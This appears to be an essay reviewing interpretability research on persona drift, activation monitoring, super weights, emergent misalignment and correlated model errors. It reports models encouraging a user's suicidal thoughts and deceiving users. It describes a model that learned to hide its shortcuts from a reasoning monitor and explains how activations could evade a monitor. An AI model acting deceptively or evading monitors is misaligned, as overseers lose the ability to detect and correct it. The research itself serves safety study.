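In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a more general direction, one that measures how far a model has moved from its usual character. They had three models of 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles, including editor, jester and ghost. Each model gave 1,200 answers per role. They discarded answers that didn't fit the role and averaged the activations over the rest. The Assistant Axis is the model's average activation when answering as itself, minus the average over the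 roles it fully played.

A separate principal component analysis of the role averages by Lu and colleagues supports this choice of direction. In each model, the first component was close to the Assistant Axis and ran from fantastical characters to roles such as reviewer and consultant. Between 4 and 19 components explained 70% of the variance among the averages. Because these are averages, the low number is weak evidence of how many dimensions character uses. On ordinary chat answers, all the persona components together explained only 19 to 34% of the variance.

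The models stayed near the Assistant end while helping simulated users with programming and writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. In one long conversation, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. Across many role-play prompts, a model's position on the axis correlated with its rate of harmful answers to the next question, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The axis is therefore useful as a warning sign but is a poor detector of harm. For example, the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but a model playing a demon gives more harmful answers.

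To limit drift, Lu and colleagues use activation capping. If $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the lowest value they allow, they change each activation $h$ to

$$h' = h - v\,\min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0).$$

With $\tau = 5$, an activation that measures 8 along the axis stays as it is, and one that measures 2 moves up to 5 along the axis but is otherwise unchanged. They set $\tau$ near the Assistant's typical value and applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect, presumably because later layers can write along the same direction again. So an overseer can't control even this direction by intervening at a single layer.

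Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that tell the model to play a harmful character. Without capping, between 65 and 89% of such prompts succeeded, so roughly 26 to 35% would still succeed after a 60% cut. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence stayed about the same, and some rose slightly.

Capping probably harms ability somewhat more than these results suggest. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the cap by comparing results on the same tests. None of those tests measures fiction or role-play, the abilities capping seems most likely to harm. In one example, a capped Qwen still played an insider-trading broker but refused the illegal requests or suggested legal alternatives. The models were also well behind the frontier, and they either had no reasoning training or ran with reasoning switched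 off.

### Training what a model would say if interrupted

If a model's silent reasoning uses directions for words it might say, training the model to say different things should also change how it reasons. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction with a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

The researchers stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through each of 10,000 tasks and inserted a question, such as whether there were principles it should be considering. To get the target answers, they gave Haiku twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and had it apply them to the task in its own words. They then removed the principles from the prompt and trained Haiku to produce these answers. The training never rewarded better behaviour on the tasks, and the tests never asked Haiku to reflect, so any improvement had to carry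 over from what it would have said if asked.

In the first test, which had 27 cases, Haiku had to write a progress report after taking over from an agent that had planted a software bug. In the second, 100 role-play instructions contained a hidden order to deceive the user, such as by playing down safety problems. A grader scored each answer from 0 (fully honest) to 1 (clearly deceptive).

| | Original model | After reflection training |
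|---|---|---|
| Fabricated bugs | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| The same, ethics-related directions removed | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden orders to deceive | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| The same, ethics-related directions removed | 0.48 | 0.23 |

After training, words such as "honestly", "ethical" and "truth" were more active in the J-space before the model wrote anything. As an ablation check, Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for 176 such words in the first test and 63 in the second. In the first test, this shrank the gap between the trained and original models by about five sixths. In the second, the gap shrank by only about a quarter, from 0.33 to 0.25, because the removal made the original model more deceptive too. Most of the improvement on that test therefore came from something else, perhaps concepts outside the word list or changes outside the J-space.

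The first result is good evidence that these directions affect what the model does. But it has the same weakness as the blackmail experiment. Confessing requires words such as "honestly", and removing the directions for those words may make a confession harder to write. Nanda likes the method but considers it weak evidence for Anthropic's wider account, since other theories of how models work could have suggested the same training.

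### What a monitor can miss

Gurnee and colleagues don't think monitoring the J-space is enough, because well-practised processing can bypass it. For example, Claude continues a Spanish passage in Spanish even after researchers change "Spanish" to "French" in the J-space. If training repeatedly rewards a form of cheating, the cheating could become just as automatic. Monitoring may therefore work better on misconduct the model has to plan on the spot than on habitual misconduct.

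The lens also has no direction for a concept without a single-token name. "Prompt injection" appears as two words, which a reader can put together, but other concepts may be spread over many words or not appear at all. When Nanda's group applied the J-lens to Qwen on ambiguous sentences, it showed single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean". Steering against these tokens made the model less likely to notice a pun or a poem. Nanda suspects that English-language models have similar states, which the lens can't show because no single English token names them.

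Better lenses might solve the vocabulary problem. A harder problem is that if developers train against what the monitor reads, the model may learn to hide the signal and keep the behaviour. This has happened with written reasoning. In October 2026, Google described a training run that had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The model then discussed its shortcuts less openly and took more shortcuts without mentioning them.

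Training against an activation monitor could work better or worse than training against a monitor that reads the model's text. A model can easily stop writing about a shortcut and still take it. If it needs a particular direction to plan the shortcut, that direction is harder to give up, and a penalty might reduce the shortcuts themselves. The J-space experiments on two-hop questions suggest that some tasks do depend on particular directions in this way. But those experiments kept the weights fixed, and with further training the model could learn to do the same tasks without those directions.

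Activations may also be easier to disguise than text, because the residual stream has no preferred axes. Suppose training penalises $d \cdot h$, the amount of a concept along direction $d$. Training can then move the concept to a perpendicular direction $d'$ and adjust the later layers to read $d'$ instead. The monitor's score falls to zero while the behaviour stays the same. Recomputing the J-lens after training should reveal a simple move like this, because the lens follows whichever directions now lead to the word. It would miss a concept that no longer lay along any word-linked direction.

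Keeping a monitor's readings out of the training objective may not be enough to keep them reliable. Reflection training never rewards a J-lens reading, yet it fills the J-space with words like "honest" and "integrity". An auditor who finds those words in such a model can't tell from the readout alone whether the model will behave honestly.

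## Whether shared structure is a single point of failure

Shared directions that are useful to an overseer could be just as useful to an attacker. Training rewards accuracy but not redundancy, so a heavily shared part may have no backup, and tests on an intact model wouldn't reveal this. If models from different developers have the same weakness, using one to check another gives less protection than it seems to.

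The worry that shared structure is a single point of failure combines three kinds of failure. Losing a part can stop a model from working at all, and anyone would notice if it started writing gibberish. A shift along one direction can leave the model fluent but change its behavior on many tasks, and if its advice became only slightly worse, it could stay in use for months. Many models can also share a weakness even if none of them contains a bottleneck.

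### One weight among billions

*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the most extreme loss, which came from removing a single weight. This can raise a model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, about a thousandfold. Accuracy on standard tests fell to the level of guessing. In Llama 7B, removing thousands of other unusually large weights, including some larger than this "super weight", did little harm.

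Apple, where the researchers worked, describes the mechanism in a summary of the paper. The super weight is in the matrix that an MLP block uses to write its output, usually in an early layer. Each output value is a weighted sum of inputs,

$$y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}x_j.$$

If one input $x_j$ is far larger than the rest, the weight $W_{ij}$ that multiplies it can determine the output $y_i$ almost alone. A larger weight that multiplies a small input matters much less. This "super weight" produces a massive activation that makes very common words such as "the" less likely. Without it, the probability of these words rises sharply and the model stops producing meaningful text.

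The super weight is a single point of failure, but it isn't a bottleneck that tasks pass through. Massive activations hardly change with the prompt, so the one it produces can't carry information to later layers about whether the task is translation or addition.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test on ten models. In the five models with published super weight locations, removing those weights ruined text prediction. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, although its accuracy on an easy multiple-choice test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. In the other five, removing the weights they selected had no measurable effect.

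They conclude that the collapse isn't universal, but the evidence is weak because their search may have missed the right weights. They selected weights in those five models by size alone, which is a poor guide to super weights. One of the five was Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of Llama 3 8B, where the published locations did cause a collapse.

Models can also depend heavily on a few neurons or experts. Qin et al. (2026), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, report that disabling 3 to 10 neurons can destroy a model's language ability. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* finds that a very small number of experts play a pivotal role in mixture-of-experts models, even though each token uses only a few of the experts.

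Random damage is unlikely to hit a super weight, since a random fault in a 7-billion-parameter model has about a one in 7 billion chance of hitting any particular weight. Compression is a more realistic danger, because it often rounds or clips unusually large values. Apple's researchers found that simple compression methods work much better if they preserve the super weight.

### How narrow training causes broad misconduct

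Emergent misalignment is the best-studied case of a shift that changes a model's behavior across many tasks. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about things unrelated to programming. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that such answers made up 20% of responses to eight selected questions, but only 6% of responses to 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course. The model therefore seems to learn something about the intent behind the code as well as how to write it.

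Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect after training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Good advice on the same subjects didn't cause it. They then searched for the internal change behind the effect.

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of GPT-4o, which gave about 2.1 million features.
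2. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 questions and selected the 1,000 features whose average activity had risen most.
3. They steered along each of these directions and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment without making the model incoherent.

The strongest feature, called the "toxic persona", is normally active on speech by morally dubious characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The rise in its activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones.

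This feature could provide an early warning. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, its activity rose substantially with 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data was bad. However, the researchers knew what misconduct they were looking for when they selected the feature, and finding one for an unknown kind of misconduct would be harder.

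The toxic persona is also only one of ten features involved, and several of the others relate to sarcasm. Steering with the toxic persona produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with some of the other features did produce more factual errors. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined features that become less active after training on bad advice. Restoring one of them, associated with the model's usual assistant persona, brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested. Yet suppressing many of these features in the original model did little to misalign it. Training on bad advice apparently both strengthens harmful personas and weakens the normal one, so an overseer could intervene on either.

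The result extends beyond GPT-4o. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) reports that steering single features in four open-weight models produced misalignment rates of up to 62% and returned misaligned models to near-normal rates.

### Separately trained models with a common direction

Soligo and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning on different sets of bad advice produces the same internal direction. They computed each direction as they would a persona vector, from misaligned and aligned answers. According to Nadaf's summary, the directions from different models had cosine similarities above 0.8 in nearly all layers. Removing one direction throughout a model cut its misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from two models trained on other data reduced their misalignment by 90% and 78%.

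This is strong evidence for a shared direction. But all of these models were fine-tuned from one released model, so the result doesn't show that models with different origins share it.

Some components that write to such a direction also recur across fine-tuned versions of a model. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical, financial or sports advice. In each version, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the original model's activations towards the misalignment direction. The same three heads were in the top five every time. They then replaced the output of each version's top five heads with what those heads produce in the original model.

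| Training data | Misaligned answers | After restoring the top five heads | After restoring random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The five heads clearly contribute to misconduct, though the test used only nine prompts. Their outputs were partly interchangeable between versions of the model. But 11 to 23% of the answers remained misaligned, so misconduct can still reach the output when all five heads function normally.

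### Where the common direction stops working

All of Haseeb and Tahir's datasets consist of bad advice, and a direction found with advice may not work for code. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared versions of Olmo-3.1-32B. The directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but the medical and insecure-code directions were almost perpendicular (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the code model's direction from the medical model raised its misalignment to 15.28%. An overseer who applied a correction from one case to another could therefore make misalignment much worse.

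Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data. They measured how close each test question was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. The closer it was, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. Changing only the format of the data, from advice to code or from code to advice, cut misalignment by about half on average.

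*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) likewise finds that misalignment carries over more easily to a new subject than to a new kind of task, which wouldn't happen if a completely general switch controlled whether a model behaved well or badly.

Nadaf's experiments suggest a broader structure that does include code. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B read identical answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious. The difference in activations gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four domains, including code. These subspaces overlapped by 51%, compared with less than 0.1% for random ones. This may be consistent with the near-zero similarity Li and colleagues found, because two perpendicular directions can lie in the same four-dimensional subspace. The two studies also used different models and methods.

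Removing the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace left it at 27.5%. But the model also didn't learn to give the bad advice in its training data, so the intervention may only have prevented it from acting as a bad adviser. Removing the subspace after ordinary fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. The subspace may be necessary for misalignment to develop, but the finished model seems to have other ways to express it, although the removal could also have been less effective at that stage.

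Models also differ greatly in how susceptible they are. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misconduct. If fine-tuning changes the rate of one kind from $r$ to $r'$, they define the shift as

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1-r}.$$

A rise from 20% to 60% is therefore a shift of 0.5, half of the possible increase. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, but only 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, the two newest models. Most of Gemma's shift was in deception, where it reached 0.425. Qwen's result isn't yet good evidence that newer models are immune, since it may have a technical cause. The adapters changed attention in only 16 of the model's 64 layers.

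Models with the same misalignment rate can misbehave in different ways. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on Betley's eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the shifts for at least one kind of misconduct differed by more than 0.20. A monitor on one common direction could therefore estimate how badly a model has changed without showing whether it has become more abusive or more deceptive.

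### Mistakes that many models make

Kaushik and colleagues, in their paper on universal weight subspaces, ask whether networks that converge on the same subspace also inherit "shared biases, capabilities, and failure modes", and whether developers should try to break the convergence. Models in one family can share flaws without converging, because a LoRA adapter leaves the base model's weights frozen. Every adapted version therefore normally keeps the base model's super weight and many of its other faults.

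Models from different families also make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a leaderboard where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when their developers and architectures differed.

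Models agreeing on wrong answers more often than chance doesn't prove that they share an internal flaw, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key would also count as shared errors. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models missed 160 of the more than 12,000 questions in one test. On one question they all chose the same "wrong" answer, which is a reason to check the key for that question.

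Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allow for tempting answers by estimating, from other models, how often two wrong answers to each question coincide. They compare the actual rate $C$ at which two models make the same mistake with the rate $E$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{C - E}{1 - E}.$$

Both rates are shares of the cases where at least one of the two models is wrong. Across 38 models and ten tests, $\kappa$ averaged roughly 0.14, where zero means no more agreement than chance.

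However, $E$ is calculated as if the two models' errors were independent. Suppose each model is wrong on 40% of questions, and that when both are wrong they agree 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 16% of questions and at least one is wrong on 64%, so $E$ is 0.6 × 16/64 = 0.15. Now suppose that all the errors fall on the harder half of the questions, where each model independently has an 80% chance of being wrong. Both are then wrong on 32% of all questions and at least one is wrong on 48%, so $C$ is 0.6 × 32/48 = 0.40 and $\kappa$ is 0.29. Shared difficulty alone can produce a larger $\kappa$ than the one observed.

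For someone using a second model as a check, how often the two models make the same mistakes matters more than why they do. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates less accurate models, because it marks their answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake. They also simulated 20 firms hiring for the same job, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been independent. Part of that gap doesn't come from shared mistakes, since even perfect judges would agree that some applicants don't fit the job.

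Choosing dissimilar models helps somewhat. Tieman and Markou compressed pairs of models' answers to open-ended questions to measure how much structure the answers shared beyond their mix of characters. The pairs that shared the least had an average $\kappa$ of 0.086, about half the 0.167 for the pairs that shared the most.

None of this shows that shared errors come from shared weight subspaces. Kaushik and colleagues compare only models of the same architecture, and say that no current method can compare subspaces across architectures. Their results therefore can't explain why accurate models with different architectures make correlated errors. The simplest explanation is probably similar training data.

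### Redundancy, repair and spreading a safeguard

One reply to this worry is that a concentrated fault is easier to find and repair. This holds well for super weights, which researchers can locate by running the model once and looking for the spike. *Superweight Surgery* deleted one from OLMo-1B and then trained a small patch to a single row of a weight matrix. Although the finished model depended on the deleted weight, the patch recovered about 93% of the lost performance. It did so through a different, more distributed circuit instead of recreating the original weight.

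Emergent misalignment also seems easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues reduced it to 0.1% in the insecure-code model by training on about 120 examples of secure code. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, reducing it to 0.5%, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code, so it had not fully unlearned the original fault.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that near-instant recovery from misalignment depended largely on differences in the length of the training answers. With equal lengths, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery, so a model that is easy to repair may be just as easy to corrupt again.

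Editing the weights directly has worked less well. Nadaf tried three ways of removing the misaligned disposition from finished models, and all failed. After one of them, steering made the model misaligned again at the same strength as before. Nadaf also describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering away from a misaligned persona during training raised misalignment from about 24% to 51%, apparently because the model learned to compensate.

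The other main reply is redundancy. Backups like those seen in self-repair could preserve an ability after damage, but they could also preserve misconduct after an overseer removes the direction that carries it. Similarly, when persona-vector researchers penalised changes along a trait's direction during training, the model learned the trait along other directions.

Safeguards may also have a single point of failure. Researchers have found that refusal of harmful requests depends on a single direction in some open models. Later work that Nadaf cites disputes this, finding that several independent directions and multi-dimensional regions can control refusal. So refusal may not have a single point of failure, even where it seems to depend on one direction.

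Spreading a safeguard over more weights isn't enough to protect it, because an update spread over many weights can still act along one direction, and a shift in that direction would disable all of it. Fine-tuning often spreads its changes over many weights already. When Subramanian and colleagues froze the 1,000 positions where a LoRA update had been largest and trained again, accuracy was about the same (62.8% against 62.7%).

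Several safeguards that fail independently would help. If each of three lets through 10% of attacks, only 0.1% get past all three, but up to 10% could if all three depend on the same direction. Independent safeguards also give an overseer more to monitor, and the overseer may not notice when one fails because the other two are still blocking attacks.
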